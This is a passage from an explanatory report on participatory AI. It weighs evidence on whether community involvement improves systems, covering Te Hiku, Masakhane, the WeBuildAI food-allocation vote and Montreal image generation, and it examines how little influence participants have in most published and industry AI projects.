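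Outside help weakens a community's control less when the helper cannot take much away. Te Hiku uses software from NVIDIA, the American chip company, which also supplied support for its processors. But the computers run in Kaitāia, on Māori land, and the recordings stay there. If NVIDIA withdrew, Te Hiku would have to find other suppliers but would still have its data and staff. Masakhane's members would have been worse off if Google had closed Colab in 2020, because many had no other way to train a model.

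Donated support can be temporary, as in another Māori project, which makes a synthetic voice. Its developer, Keegan, wanted guardianship of the voice to rest outside the university, so he found a Wellington company, Catalyst IT, which donated web hosting and the computing power to run the model for a year. After that, someone has to pay for hosting and computing or the voice will stop working, whoever has guardianship of it.

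Volunteers' time is also scarce. Because the evaluators were unpaid, Nekoto and colleagues did not tell them how many sentences to check, and the number ranged from 30 to 120 per text. Nine of the 41 African target languages got a human check. The others had only automatic scores, which the nine human checks had shown to be unreliable. Te Hiku avoided much of this problem by asking thousands of people for a few minutes each. That works for reading phrases aloud, but not for tasks that need skill and patience, such as correcting medical terms in Igbo.

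### Have general-purpose models caught up?

Masakhane's 2020 models are certainly out of date. They were small, and each handled a single pair of languages. A leading general-purpose model of 2026 would very likely beat them in Swahili or Hausa, which have tens of millions of speakers and a fair amount of text online. The result is much harder to guess for Dendi, which has about 257,000 speakers and had no Wikipedia articles in 2020. General-purpose models learn from existing text, and Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty* puts the share of widely used training data that reflects African linguistic contexts below 1%. The 2026 grants for basic collections in Krio and Tumbuka also suggest that large models do not yet handle those languages well, since funders would otherwise have less reason to pay for the work.

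Te Hiku has a better claim to be ahead. The Institute of Directors' *Future-proofing te reo with data science* cites *Time* magazine's report that Te Hiku's speech recogniser outperformed similar attempts by major international technology companies. The 92% figure from that comparison was still circulating in May 2026, but general-purpose models have improved a great deal since the comparison was made, so it is weak evidence that Te Hiku still leads. Settling the question would require testing Te Hiku's system and the latest commercial models on the same new recordings, including bilingual speech.

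They would also have to agree on what counts as a good result. Jones told Scoop, a New Zealand news site, that models should meet Māori standards, not a global benchmark set by people who do not know the language. He worries more about bad pronunciation than about having no tool, because harming a language can be "worse than doing nothing at all". A word error rate counts a lost dialect word the same as a misheard filler word. Te Hiku's researchers have made their own benchmark, under the title "Fit for our purpose, not yours". Keeping such test recordings private also prevents companies' models from learning the answers in advance.

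If a commercial model overtook Te Hiku's, the station would keep most of what it has built. It made its first recogniser with DeepSpeech, an open-source program, and has since moved to NVIDIA's toolkit while keeping the recordings. It could replace the software again fairly easily, but it would be much harder to persuade 2,500 people to lend their voices a second time if a company had misused them.

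## Does participation make technology better?

Masakhane and Te Hiku made useful tools, but neither project ran alongside a similar one without community participation, so nobody can tell how much participation contributed to the results. AI researchers have rarely made such comparisons. Researchers in office software, public health and foreign aid have made many more, because people in those fields have debated participation for decades.

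### Office software

Since the late 1970s, many developers have assumed that involving users leads to better systems. Bano and Zowghi's *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success* (2014) covers 87 studies from 1980 to 2012 that tested this assumption. The body of the paper classes 59 studies as positive, 7 as negative and 21 as uncertain, while the abstract gives 52, 12 and 23. On either count, most of the studies favoured involvement.

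A tally like this ignores how large the benefits were and gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. Only 11 of the 87 studies were experiments. Forty-six were surveys, which mostly record people's opinions about how a project went. Someone who likes a system may remember the consultation more kindly, and a well-run company may both consult its users and write good software. About two thirds of the surveys found a benefit, compared with only 40% of the case studies, in which researchers look closely at particular projects.

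Abelein, Sharp and Paech (2013), in *Does Involving Users in Software Development Really Influence System Success?*, gathered correlations between user involvement and success from 86 studies. Of 133 correlations, 123 (92%) were positive, which they call a robust effect. But they kept only statistically significant correlations, meaning those too strong to attribute easily to chance, so a study that found no relationship would have been excluded. The 92% is therefore the share of significant correlations that were positive, and can't show how often studies found a relationship at all. The most common measure of success was user satisfaction. For finishing on time and within budget, nine correlations were positive and three negative, ranging from −0.47 to 0.51.

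In *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (2008), Jun He and William King pooled the effect sizes from 82 studies and concluded that participation is "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". It improved people's attitudes and their use of a system more than it improved productivity. If a project needs people to accept the system, they recommend involving users in ways that make them feel it matters to them. If it needs to raise productivity, they recommend having users supply knowledge that the developers lack. Patients who helped write the clinic chatbot's conversations might well like it more, but that would not show that it missed fewer urgent cases.

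### Games for healthier habits

Testing a product on people who had no part in designing it is more informative. DeSmet, Thompson and colleagues (2016), in *Is Participatory Design Associated with the Effectiveness of Serious Digital Games*, did this with 58 computer games meant to improve habits such as diet and exercise. The games had been tested in 61 randomised studies, which assigned people by chance to play a game or join a comparison group. DeSmet and colleagues sorted the games by how the designers had involved future players. Some designers had not involved them at all, some had only let them test a finished version, and others had used participatory design, in which players gave ideas from an early stage or worked as equal partners.

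Researchers expected participatory design to make games better at changing players' behaviour, but found the opposite. Games that players had only tested improved behaviour by 0.520 standard deviations, which puts the average player ahead of about 70% of the comparison group. Games made with participatory design improved it by 0.075, which puts the average player ahead of about 53%, where 50% would mean no effect. Participatory games also did less for players' confidence that they could change their habits (0.171) than games made without any user involvement (0.384).

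The studies randomly assigned players to games, but the choice of design method was not random. Teams that chose participatory design may have had less money or a harder audience, so the method may not have caused the weaker results. The effect for tested games is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.150 to 0.890. Even so, these are the best-measured outcomes in the software research, and they do not support the idea that more involvement produces a more effective product.

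Games were more effective when players had helped to design the challenge, and less effective when they had helped to design the characters or the game world. Overall, asking players for ideas and feedback worked better than making them equal partners. This may be because people know what they enjoy but not necessarily what will change their habits. DeSmet and colleagues point out that involvement may still affect how many people take up a game, which a trial cannot measure if it gives participants the game.

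### Public health

*The effectiveness of community engagement in public health interventions for disadvantaged groups* (O'Mara-Eves, Brunton and colleagues, 2015) pooled 131 controlled studies of programmes on issues such as smoking, breastfeeding and obesity. All but 18 of the studies took place in the United States, and most of the programmes served ethnic minorities or people on low incomes. In each programme, community members helped identify the problem, design the programme or deliver it.

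These programmes improved health behaviour by 0.33 standard deviations, which puts the average participant ahead of about 63% of the comparison group. The effect on health itself, such as weight or cholesterol, was 0.16. Across the twenty studies that measured behaviour again later, the average effect was 0.09, with a range from −0.23 to 0.34, which includes zero. The follow-up results varied so widely that O'Mara-Eves and colleagues doubt the average means much.

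It is harder to tell whether community involvement caused the improvement, because most studies compared a programme involving the community with usual care, a different programme or nothing. The effect of involvement is therefore mixed up with the effects of the rest of the programme. Only 13 studies compared two programmes that differed solely in whether community members were involved. Their average effect was 0.34, almost the same as in the other studies.

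That is evidence for engagement, but it may not be evidence for giving people a say. The example O'Mara-Eves and colleagues describe compared healthy-eating lessons taught by peers with the same lessons taught by other people, so it tests the effect of who delivers a programme, not of who decides what is in it. The table sorts the effects on health behaviour by what community members did.

| What community members did | Effect on health behaviour | Number of estimates |
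|---|---|---|
| Delivered the programme | 0.47 | 38 |
| Collaborated with professionals on the design | 0.32 | 16 |
| Identified the need and organised themselves | 0.31 | 17 |
| Gave views when professionals consulted them | 0.25 | 27 |
| Other or little involvement | 0.17 | 7 |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Programmes that community members delivered were also smaller, and probably more intensive, since many worked with one person at a time. Still, communities that identified the need themselves did no better than those that collaborated with professionals, though they should have done best if more power led to better results.

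A later review of fewer studies had broadly similar results. In *Do multiple community-based interventions on health promotion tackle health inequalities?*, Nickel and von dem Knesebeck (2020) found 23 suitable papers published since 1999, 13 of which reported overall improvements for disadvantaged communities.

### Village grants in Sierra Leone

Aid agencies have gone further than most health programmes by giving villages money and letting them decide how to spend it. The economists Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel tested this approach, called community-driven development, in 236 villages in Sierra Leone (*Reshaping Institutions*, 2012). A lottery chose half the villages to receive grants of a few thousand dollars. Facilitators helped these villages plan projects and pressed for women and young people to take part.

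The villages with grants had better local facilities and more economic activity. But the economists found no lasting change in how villages made decisions, how well people worked together or how much women and young people were involved. When the team returned eleven years after the programme began, the gains in facilities and economic activity had lasted, and local institutions had improved modestly. The other villages received no grant, so the trial measured the combined effect of money and participation, not whether villages spent the money better than officials would have.

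*Localizing Development* (2013), a World Bank report by Ghazala Mansuri and Vijayendra Rao, reviewed almost 500 studies of participatory development programmes. Mansuri and Rao found little evidence that the programmes build lasting cooperation. Better-connected people often gained the most, a problem known as elite capture.

### A vote between models in Pittsburgh

The most detailed attempt to measure results in AI took place at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to shelters, food pantries and similar organisations. Staff dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation, and on a busy day one dispatcher might handle more than a hundred donations. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the organisations got 70% of the donations.

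The nonprofit wanted an algorithm that would share the food more fairly. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poor neighbourhoods could mean longer drives for volunteers. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, let the people involved settle this trade-off. Min Kyung Lee, who led the work, also ran the experiment on dividing goods among the members of a group. Over a year, 23 participants took part: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who answered together) and six donors. They built the algorithm as follows:

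1. The researchers chose eight factors that people had mentioned in earlier interviews, such as travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's area and the weeks since its last donation.
2. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients and picked the one that should get the food.
3. A program searched for the weights that best reproduced each person's choices. A recipient's score is the sum of its factors multiplied by their weights: score = w₁ × travel time + w₂ × poverty rate + … and so on for every factor. The larger the gap between two scores, the more confidently the model predicts which recipient the person would pick.
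4. Fifteen participants also wrote their own rules, by deciding how many points a recipient should get for each factor.
5. These fifteen compared their two models on 50 new pairs and chose the one that represented them better, without being told which was which. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.
6. For every donation, each person's model ranks all the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda rule combines the rankings. If there are m recipients, a model gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second and none to its last. The recipient with the most points comes first.
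7. The dispatcher sees the top twelve, with an explanation of each, and makes the decision.

Suppose two models rank three pantries. One puts A first, B second and C last, and the other puts B first, C second and A last. Under the Borda rule, A gets 2 + 0 points, B gets 1 + 2 and C gets 0 + 1, so B wins. The rule tends to favour options that many voters find acceptable over options that some love and others reject.

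The models predicted people's choices fairly well but imperfectly. Lee and colleagues report that, for 14 participants, the learned models predicted the new choices correctly 83% of the time on average and the hand-written rules 78%, when guessing would give 50%. One volunteer's learned model was right only 56% of the time, although her own rules were right 80% of the time. An early account of the project, in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), had put the accuracy at roughly 90%.

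Nearly all the participants thought that the nonprofit's staff should have the most influence, because they know the whole operation. Averaging everyone's suggestions gave the staff 46 votes out of 100, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. The researchers then split each group's votes among its members, so one staff member had about 15 votes and one recipient organisation had 3. The nonprofit held nearly half the votes on a system meant to correct its own habits. The people who eat the food had no vote, because the nonprofit had no contact details for them and the researchers judged that these people knew too little about how the service worked. Staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests.

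Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had allocated between March and August 2018, comparing its choices with the dispatchers'.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index: 0 = all get the same, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
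| Typical (median) poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food much more evenly, shortened the typical trip and slightly favoured poorer areas. Choosing recipients at random would have spread the food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but would not have favoured people in greater need.

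A replay of old donations leaves out some of what happens in practice, such as a dispatcher choosing the third suggestion instead of the first. A more important limitation is that Lee and colleagues compared their algorithm with busy dispatchers, not with an algorithm that engineers had designed by themselves. A programmer told to balance distance, poverty and the time since the last donation might quickly have written one that worked just as well. The experiment is good evidence that software can allocate food better than an overworked dispatcher, but weak evidence that participation made the software better.

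Participation did uncover a preference that a programmer could easily have missed. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers' models gave recipients' needs as much weight as travel time. One staff member began to wonder whether the nonprofit heard mainly from volunteers who complained. If the programmer had asked only the staff, the algorithm might have given too much weight to distance. But a survey of volunteers could have revealed the same preference, and would have cost much less than a year of sessions.

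The participants were clearly happier with the process. All of them said the nonprofit's openness to several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight also came to see the nonprofit more favourably, partly because they had learned how hard its choices were. But one volunteer trusted the nonprofit less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, the factors that mattered most to her.

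Researchers still cite the voting method as a model. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using it to govern AI systems that combine parts built by different contributors, but its authors did not try this. They assembled and ran their own systems centrally.

### Images of streets in Montreal

A more recent project compared an AI model that communities had helped to adjust with the original version. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes two years of work with 30 community organisations in Montreal on software that generates images of public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts of what makes a place inclusive, which the project reduced to six criteria. People then compared pairs of images against these criteria 37,710 times, and Mushkani used their choices to retrain Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator.

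At a workshop, residents made 2,100 comparisons between images from the retrained model and the original. They preferred the retrained model in 700 cases and the original in 300, and had no preference in 1,100. Residents therefore chose the retrained model 70% of the time when they had a preference, but in more than half of all cases two years of community work made no difference they cared about. Mushkani argues that a city should treat the neutral answers as a sign that values are unsettled, and should not force the model to pick a side.

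The original model had received no extra training for this task, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one in Pittsburgh. Some of the gain may come simply from additional training on pictures of streets, whoever chose them. A fairer baseline would be the same model retrained on an equal number of comparisons by paid workers with no link to Montreal.

### Missing failures

Researchers publish successes more readily than failures, and journals prefer them. This publication bias can make almost any method look better than it is. O'Mara-Eves and colleagues checked for it by plotting each study's effect against its precision. Without it, small, imprecise studies should scatter evenly around the average. In their plot, the imprecise studies tended to show larger effects, which can mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. They believe their search method gave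 some protection, because they found most studies through earlier reviews that had also looked for unpublished reports.

Researchers can also choose which results to emphasise after seeing the data. To prevent this, the Sierra Leone team wrote down its hypotheses and methods before the analysis. It then showed that, without the plan, it could have picked results to argue, wrongly, either that the programme had strengthened village institutions or that it had weakened them.

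AI projects have few of these protections. The team that runs a participatory project usually also evaluates it, often by interviewing the people who stayed to the end. Partnerships that collapse before producing any software rarely lead to a paper, and Majumdar and colleagues cite an estimate that most AI projects for social impact never get past research and development. The published record therefore probably makes participation look more successful than it is. The size of this bias is hard to estimate because nobody keeps a register of participatory AI projects that would show which ones went unpublished.

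### What carries over to AI

The finding most likely to hold for AI is that people who take part are more satisfied with the result. It appears in the software research and among the participants in Pittsburgh. This satisfaction helps when a system depends on people being willing to use it.

The health research applies less well to technology. Its largest effects came from programmes that community members delivered themselves. A neighbour who teaches a class can offer credibility and sympathy that software cannot. A closer equivalent would be a clinic that trained some patients to help others use its chatbot. That might work very well, but it would not show that patients should design the chatbot.

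Local knowledge seems to help most when it supplies specific facts that the builders lack. The speakers who checked Masakhane's translations found that several systems with good automatic scores were unusable, and the Pittsburgh volunteers corrected a mistaken belief about driving. The games are a reason not to assume that the same people will be equally good at every part of the design.

*The Right to AI* (2025) still lists comparisons of participatory and non-participatory AI systems as possible research. For example, two teams with equal budgets could each build the clinic's chatbot, one together with patients and receptionists and the other with only a survey and expert advice. New patients would be randomly assigned to one of the two chatbots, and the clinic would count missed emergencies, false alarms and people who gave up.

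A single pair of chatbots would prove little, since one team might be better at its job, so the experiment would need many clinics. Another difficulty, according to DeSmet and colleagues, is that designers may discover what matters only while working with users, and so cannot specify beforehand what the comparison should hold constant. If the patients decided that the clinic needed another receptionist, the researchers would have to compare a chatbot with a person answering the phone.

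## How much influence do participants have in AI projects?

Participants have little say in most published AI projects that call themselves participatory. The main evidence is a review by Delgado and colleagues, who placed most of 80 projects near the consulting end of their four modes of participation. A trial like the one with two chatbots would have to specify how much say the patients get.

### The 80 papers

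Delgado and colleagues searched a large library of computing research and several leading AI conferences for words such as "participatory", "co-design" and "deliberation". They kept papers that described designing an AI system with participatory methods and excluded those that only recommended or criticised such methods. Two of the researchers then sorted every paper by the four questions in their framework and discussed any disagreements.

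| Question | What most projects did | What few projects did |
|---|---|---|
| Why involve people? | All 80 wanted to improve the user experience, and 52 wanted to fit the system to people's preferences and values | 8 wanted participants to help shape the system's scope or purpose |
| What can they influence? | All 80 took input on the user interface | 8 took input on the model itself |
| Who takes part? | Project leads chose the participants in 74 | 6 found participants through a relationship with a community, and 3 involved community members from start to finish |
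| How do they take part? | 68 asked for preferences or values, and 57 of those met people only once | 18 met the same people more than once |

Patients who comment on the clinic's interface might improve the wording of a reminder, but the model determines how sure the system must be that a message describes an emergency before it alerts a nurse. That threshold sets the balance between missed emergencies and false alarms. Only eight projects in the review invited participants' views on the model, including its type, the information it uses and its goal. The review does not show how often developers followed this input.

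None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI. This is partly because of how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers. If residents had persuaded a research team to drop the idea, the team would have had no AI system to write about, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often communities reject AI. Still, in all 80 projects somebody had decided to use AI, and the participants could not reverse that decision.

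Delgado and colleagues acknowledge that their review may also have missed work published in journals, in reports from policy institutes or described in other terms. It probably includes too few projects that communities own, because a broadcaster like Te Hiku Media has no need to publish at computing conferences. The review covers work that researchers publish and call participatory, which is only part of what communities do with AI.

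### Why researchers settle for less

Delgado and colleagues also invited 23 of the papers' authors to an interview, and 12 agreed. Seven worked at universities, three in industry, one at a nonprofit and one in the public sector. Many had wanted to give participants more influence than they did.

Lack of time was a common obstacle. Academic projects often have to fit into a semester, which is too short to get to know a community. One interviewee said that in practice "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Lack of money was another obstacle. One academic had started a multi-year project in the hope of finding outside funding later. If it never comes, the project ends early and the participants are left with nothing.

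Management targets narrowed what participants could discuss. One interviewee explained that performance indicators "trickle down" from the top, so anyone who wants to put participants' interests first has to fight management for them. Other interviewees had to include people the business needed, or the project's sponsors, alongside the people they had meant to involve. The law can also exclude the people most affected. An interviewee working on social welfare pointed out that children had a stake in the system but no legal capacity to make decisions about it.

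The division of labour within teams weakened participants' influence further. User experience specialists usually ran the sessions and passed the results on to the engineers. One interviewee said these specialists talked to participants a lot, "but I hardly got to talk to them at all". This spares participants a lot of jargon, but the people who build the model may never hear an objection in the participants' own words.

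Several interviewees defended limited participation as better than none, but Delgado and colleagues argue that it can be worse, because it can exploit people's labour, strengthen those who already have power or take the place of a more serious process. For example, a clinic that has held one evening meeting can tell patients who ask for more involvement that it has already consulted them.

The interviewees were all researchers and practitioners, so they could describe their own regrets better than the participants' experience. Delgado and colleagues say future studies should ask participants whether and how they want to take part.

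### Work, consultation and justice

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn that people use the word "participation" for arrangements that treat participants very differently. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice.

Participation as work means supplying, labelling or correcting the data that an AI system needs. People often do it without noticing. Someone who sorts photos to prove to a website that they are human may be labelling them for an AI system, and people who use Google Maps supply the movement data behind its traffic predictions. Most of them get no pay or acknowledgement.

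In participation as consultation, designers ask people for their views at certain points, through short projects such as workshops and hackathons. Companies may avoid longer partnerships because of the cost or to protect their intellectual property. Sloane and colleagues warn that when a city requires a workshop before granting a permit, the workshop can become a performance that changes nothing.

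Participation as justice means a long partnership with frequent contact, in which designers work with people to address the causes of harm. Sloane and colleagues include groups that resist a technology, such as a residents' association in Brooklyn. They doubt that companies can build such partnerships well, because companies make money by spreading one product across many markets at little extra cost, and each new place would need its own partnership at added cost.

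Unlike the four modes, this classification shows that people can spend a lot of time on AI without having much say in it. Someone who labels data every day for years spends far more time on AI than a patient who attends three evening meetings, but may have less say than a patient who fills in a questionnaire.

Sloane and colleagues use the term participation-washing for presenting a project as participatory when the people involved had no real influence or served as cheap labour. They had seen this in other fields, such as international development, where powerful agencies manufactured the consent of local communities. Corsi, Melis and colleagues, in *From inclusion to illusion*, treat it as a form of ethics-washing, in which an organisation uses the language of ethics to build trust in its brand. They recommend examining who holds power in a process, what its goals are, who takes part and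 in what setting. Their paper is conceptual, so it does not show how common the practice is.

Giving participants little influence is not in itself participation-washing. A clinic that asks patients to rank some features and calls this a survey misleads nobody. It would be participation-washing if the clinic then advertised a chatbot "designed by patients". Most of the 80 papers fall between these cases. They call their work participatory, a word with no agreed meaning, but they also report what participants did in enough detail for Delgado and colleagues to count it.

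### Labelling data

Data labelling is the clearest example of participation as work. ImageNet, a dataset that laid the foundations for modern image recognition, contains millions of photos taken by hundreds of thousands of people. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, labelled the photos. Their answers shaped every system trained on the dataset, but they did not choose the categories or decide how the labels would be used.

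*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. A few of these studies cover labelling. In the earlier ones, AI teams saw labelling as low-status work and passed it to outside suppliers. Labellers, especially in poorer countries, had bad working conditions and little recognition, and the work eroded their skills. In more recent studies, some teams have written guidelines on fair pay, revised their pay structures or offered mental health support.

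Labellers still have few ways to influence the systems they work on. They face tight deadlines, usually work through suppliers or platforms that separate them from the AI team, and have few channels for objecting to instructions that might introduce bias. Suppose the clinic's developer pays labellers to mark messages as urgent or routine, and the instructions omit a local expression for chest pain. A labeller who knows the expression may have nobody to tell, so the chatbot would learn the mistake and patients would be harmed.

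Deng and colleagues left out studies that looked only at online workers, so the reports of improvement come largely from the employers' side. Those reports also do not show that better pay has come with more control. In the 2022 version of *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues describe how payment can be part of the problem. When critics objected that face datasets contained too few people from minority groups, Google sent contractors to collect selfies and signed consent forms from people in these groups in exchange for small rewards. Sloane and colleagues say that people in such schemes often cannot afford to refuse the money and may receive partial or misleading information.

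Some workers have tried to gain influence by organising. Lupetti and colleagues describe Dynamo, a platform where Amazon Mechanical Turk workers could discuss shared problems and campaign together. In six months, 470 workers registered and discussed 22 ideas, two of which became active campaigns. One produced guidelines for academics on fair pay, privacy and respectful treatment. The other was a set of letters to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, objecting to media portrayals of the workers as downtrodden.

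Sloane and colleagues want to call data labelling a form of participation because the name draws attention to what developers owe labellers, including consent, pay and a chance to opt out. Lupetti and colleagues doubt that it qualifies. The disagreement is mostly about the word, but it affects what companies can claim. If labelling counts as participation, a company could truthfully report that thousands of people had participated in its product when they had only followed its instructions.

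### Inside companies

Most of the 80 papers came from researchers, and companies publish much less about how they involve people. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) tried to fill this gap in *Going public*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI. Between September 2022 and January 2023 they interviewed nine people at companies developing AI and three outside experts.

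The interviewees liked the idea of public participation but could name few examples from their own work, and tended to list methods they had heard of instead. They most often mentioned consulting people outside the company, who were generally experts and not members of the public. Groves and colleagues concluded that such efforts were piecemeal and gave participants no power to make decisions.

Interviewees gave several explanations. Participation was expensive, and its benefits were hard to measure. No one was clearly responsible for it, and people who took it on got little recognition. Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned, which they might regard as intellectual property. One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person worried that colleagues would talk to some Black people, hear that a product was fine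 and declare it fair.

Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations, and many of the people who accepted were already interested in participation. They should have known about their companies' participatory projects, so their lack of examples suggests there were few. However, interviewees may have kept quiet about confidential work.

These interviews took place around the launch of ChatGPT, and the industry has changed a lot since. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reports a newer and larger study, which surveyed 130 people who work on AI, asking most questions about one specific system, and interviewed ten of them.

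One survey found that companies mainly involved the people who buy or use their products. Of the respondents, 58% had involved typical users and 23% had involved experts in the field. Only 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said that their system affected the public. Only 11% had involved people who were affected without using the system, although 32% said that there were such people. The usual methods were testing a prototype (42%) and testing how easy a product was to use (41%), both of which normally happen after the main decisions.

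None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives together with its users or other affected people. Nearly all said managers or a client had set them. Three had used outside views to check whether an objective was worth pursuing, which at least gave people a chance to show that it was not. Eight said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with commercial interests. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want", much like the instruction Groves and colleagues had heard about more than two years earlier.

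Kallina and colleagues also read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the World Health Organization and the OECD. Of these organisations, 26 recommend involving people, partly to rebalance decision-making power. In the survey, only 11% of practitioners gave the similar reason of wanting to give agency to the people the system affects. Companies may therefore follow the advice to involve people without sharing its purpose.

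The survey is useful but does not represent the whole industry. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had to rely on their word that they worked on AI. The interviewees had volunteered for further research on participation, so they were probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

### Has the picture changed?

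Companies seem to involve users more than they used to. Deng and colleagues found little evidence of user involvement in studies before 2022. Since 2023, studies have described users testing products, auditing them for bias and deliberately trying to make them misbehave, a practice called red-teaming. Some companies also pass complaints from customer service to the teams that check for harm.

But this involvement usually begins after a company has settled the core features, and participants' feedback often reaches developers through other staff. Deng and colleagues conclude that it serves mainly to find faults and has little effect on a system's basic design or governance. Companies also struggle to recruit marginalised people, partly because of restrictions on collecting demographic data, and managers are reluctant to show outsiders unfinished features. The paper's conclusion is unflattering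 to industry, even though five of its nine authors work at Microsoft, which might make them sympathetic to it.

Nobody has repeated Delgado and colleagues' count of 80 papers in the same way for participatory projects in general. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a separate review by Corbett and colleagues, which ranked academic projects on Arnstein's ladder and found that most only informed or consulted people. That review supports the original finding, but it came out the same year as Delgado's, so it cannot show whether anything has changed since.

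The closest thing to a later count is *Voices in the Loop*, an atlas of 131 projects by Mushkani (2026), who also ran the image project in Montreal. Its findings look much more encouraging. The main forms of participation in the atlas are community-led projects, co-design and involvement in governance, and people most often take part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or governing it.

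Much of the difference comes from the selection rules. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions, and excluded those that merely tested products on users. Many of the 80 papers might not have qualified. The atlas also covers public and humanitarian projects, not just research. It therefore cannot show that the typical project now gives people more influence, but it documents many exceptions to the pattern that Delgado and colleagues found.

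"Documented" is also a fairly weak standard. Mushkani kept some borderline cases because they had a licence or an entry in a city's public register of algorithms. This evidence can show that people have a way to object, but not that anyone has changed a decision. The searches were mainly in English and German, so they probably missed projects elsewhere.

Even in the atlas, people rarely take part in developing or training the model. Only eight of the 80 earlier projects took input on it. This may be the hardest part to open to participants, because it requires technical explanation and because many teams now start with a model that another company has trained.

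Other recent work gives little reason to think the typical project has changed. *The Right to AI* examines nine participatory projects and finds that many share knowledge more than power. Lupetti and colleagues wrote in 2026 that participation still tends to be short and consultative. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), an interview study, calls participatory ideals "structurally unachievable in the status quo". It argues that well-meaning practitioners can make small improvements but will hit an "ethical glass ceiling" unless regulation or other large reforms remove the barriers.

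That claim is too strong for AI as a whole, because Te Hiku Media owns its data and chooses its projects, although it depends on public money. It does fit what company practitioners told Groves, Kallina and their colleagues. Their employers reward them for products that sell, and this incentive conflicts with a participatory process that could conclude that a product should not exist.

### When is consultation enough?

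Not every consultation is a failure. Delgado and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and Sloane and colleagues accept short consultations when they are the most feasible and desirable option, provided the organisers design them for the particular setting and ask the right people.

Consultation makes the most sense when a decision is small and easy to reverse. If the clinic is deciding whether to send reminders one or two days before an appointment, a short questionnaire is enough. Forming a committee would waste patients' time, and the clinic can change the timing next month if they dislike it. Patients may also want the clinic to make such decisions without asking them. One of Delgado's interviewees said that people who had to help with every decision would be left without "a life to live".

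Replacing the telephone line with the chatbot is a different sort of decision, because it could shut some patients out altogether and would be hard to reverse once the receptionists had gone. A questionnaire would let the clinic collect patients' views without having to respond to them. The clinic could still make the final decision, but patients would need to see the alternatives, question the managers and get reasons if the clinic went against their advice.

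The amount of participation should depend on how much a decision affects people and how easily they can avoid or undo it. Companies do not appear to work this way. Kallina and colleagues tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it, and found no significant difference for users, affected non-users or the general public. So few respondents had involved the public that the survey could have missed a modest difference, but if companies matched participation to impact, the difference should have been clear.

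The organiser also usually decides which decisions count as small. A clinic could consult patients properly on a dozen minor points and never mention the telephone line, because managers considered it a staffing matter. None of the 80 projects involved participants in early discussions of how the process would work or what their role would be. Such a discussion need not take long. Before the clinic writes its questionnaire, it could show a few patients and receptionists the full list of upcoming decisions and ask which ones they want a say in.

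## Who speaks for a community?

Somebody has to choose the few patients who will see the clinic's list of decisions. People with office jobs may want to book at midnight, patients who cannot text want to keep the phone line, and relatives who book for someone else want whatever gets an answer soonest. No single patient can speak for all of them, and the patients who are easiest to reach would probably manage best with a chatbot.

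Researchers often start with whoever is easy to reach. In 47 of the 80 AI projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, project leads chose participants by what they presumed about people's backgrounds, and then recruited whoever was at hand or volunteered. One interviewee described the approach as "just talk to some of your friends". Another regretted starting with people the team could easily contact, because this left out the groups the team wanted to help. Bondre, in an essay for the Technical University of Munich, describes a common result, in which educated, tech-savvy participants dominate a project that claims to represent a whole community.

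### Elite capture

Development aid had a similar enthusiasm for participation decades earlier. Campaigners objected that Western experts were deciding what poor countries needed, and aid agencies responded by bringing villagers into planning. Once this had become routine, there was a backlash, including *Participation: The New Tyranny?* (Cooke and Kothari, 2001), a collection of essays by social scientists and development workers.

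*Tyranny/Transformation* (Christens and Speer, 2006) summarises the three kinds of tyranny that Cooke and Kothari identify in their opening chapter. First, agencies and funders keep control of decisions, while participation makes those decisions look local. Second, meetings hide inequalities inside the village and sometimes make them worse. Third, participation has become so popular that planners no longer consider alternatives, such as relying on experts.

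Inequalities within the village determine who speaks. Planning meetings are public, so a labourer who contradicts a landowner has to go on living next to him after the agency's facilitator has left. The facilitator therefore records as "local knowledge" what people felt able to say in front of their neighbours. Villagers also learn which projects outsiders like to fund, and ask for those to get jobs or payments. A process that agencies introduced to give women and the poor a voice can thus exclude them further.

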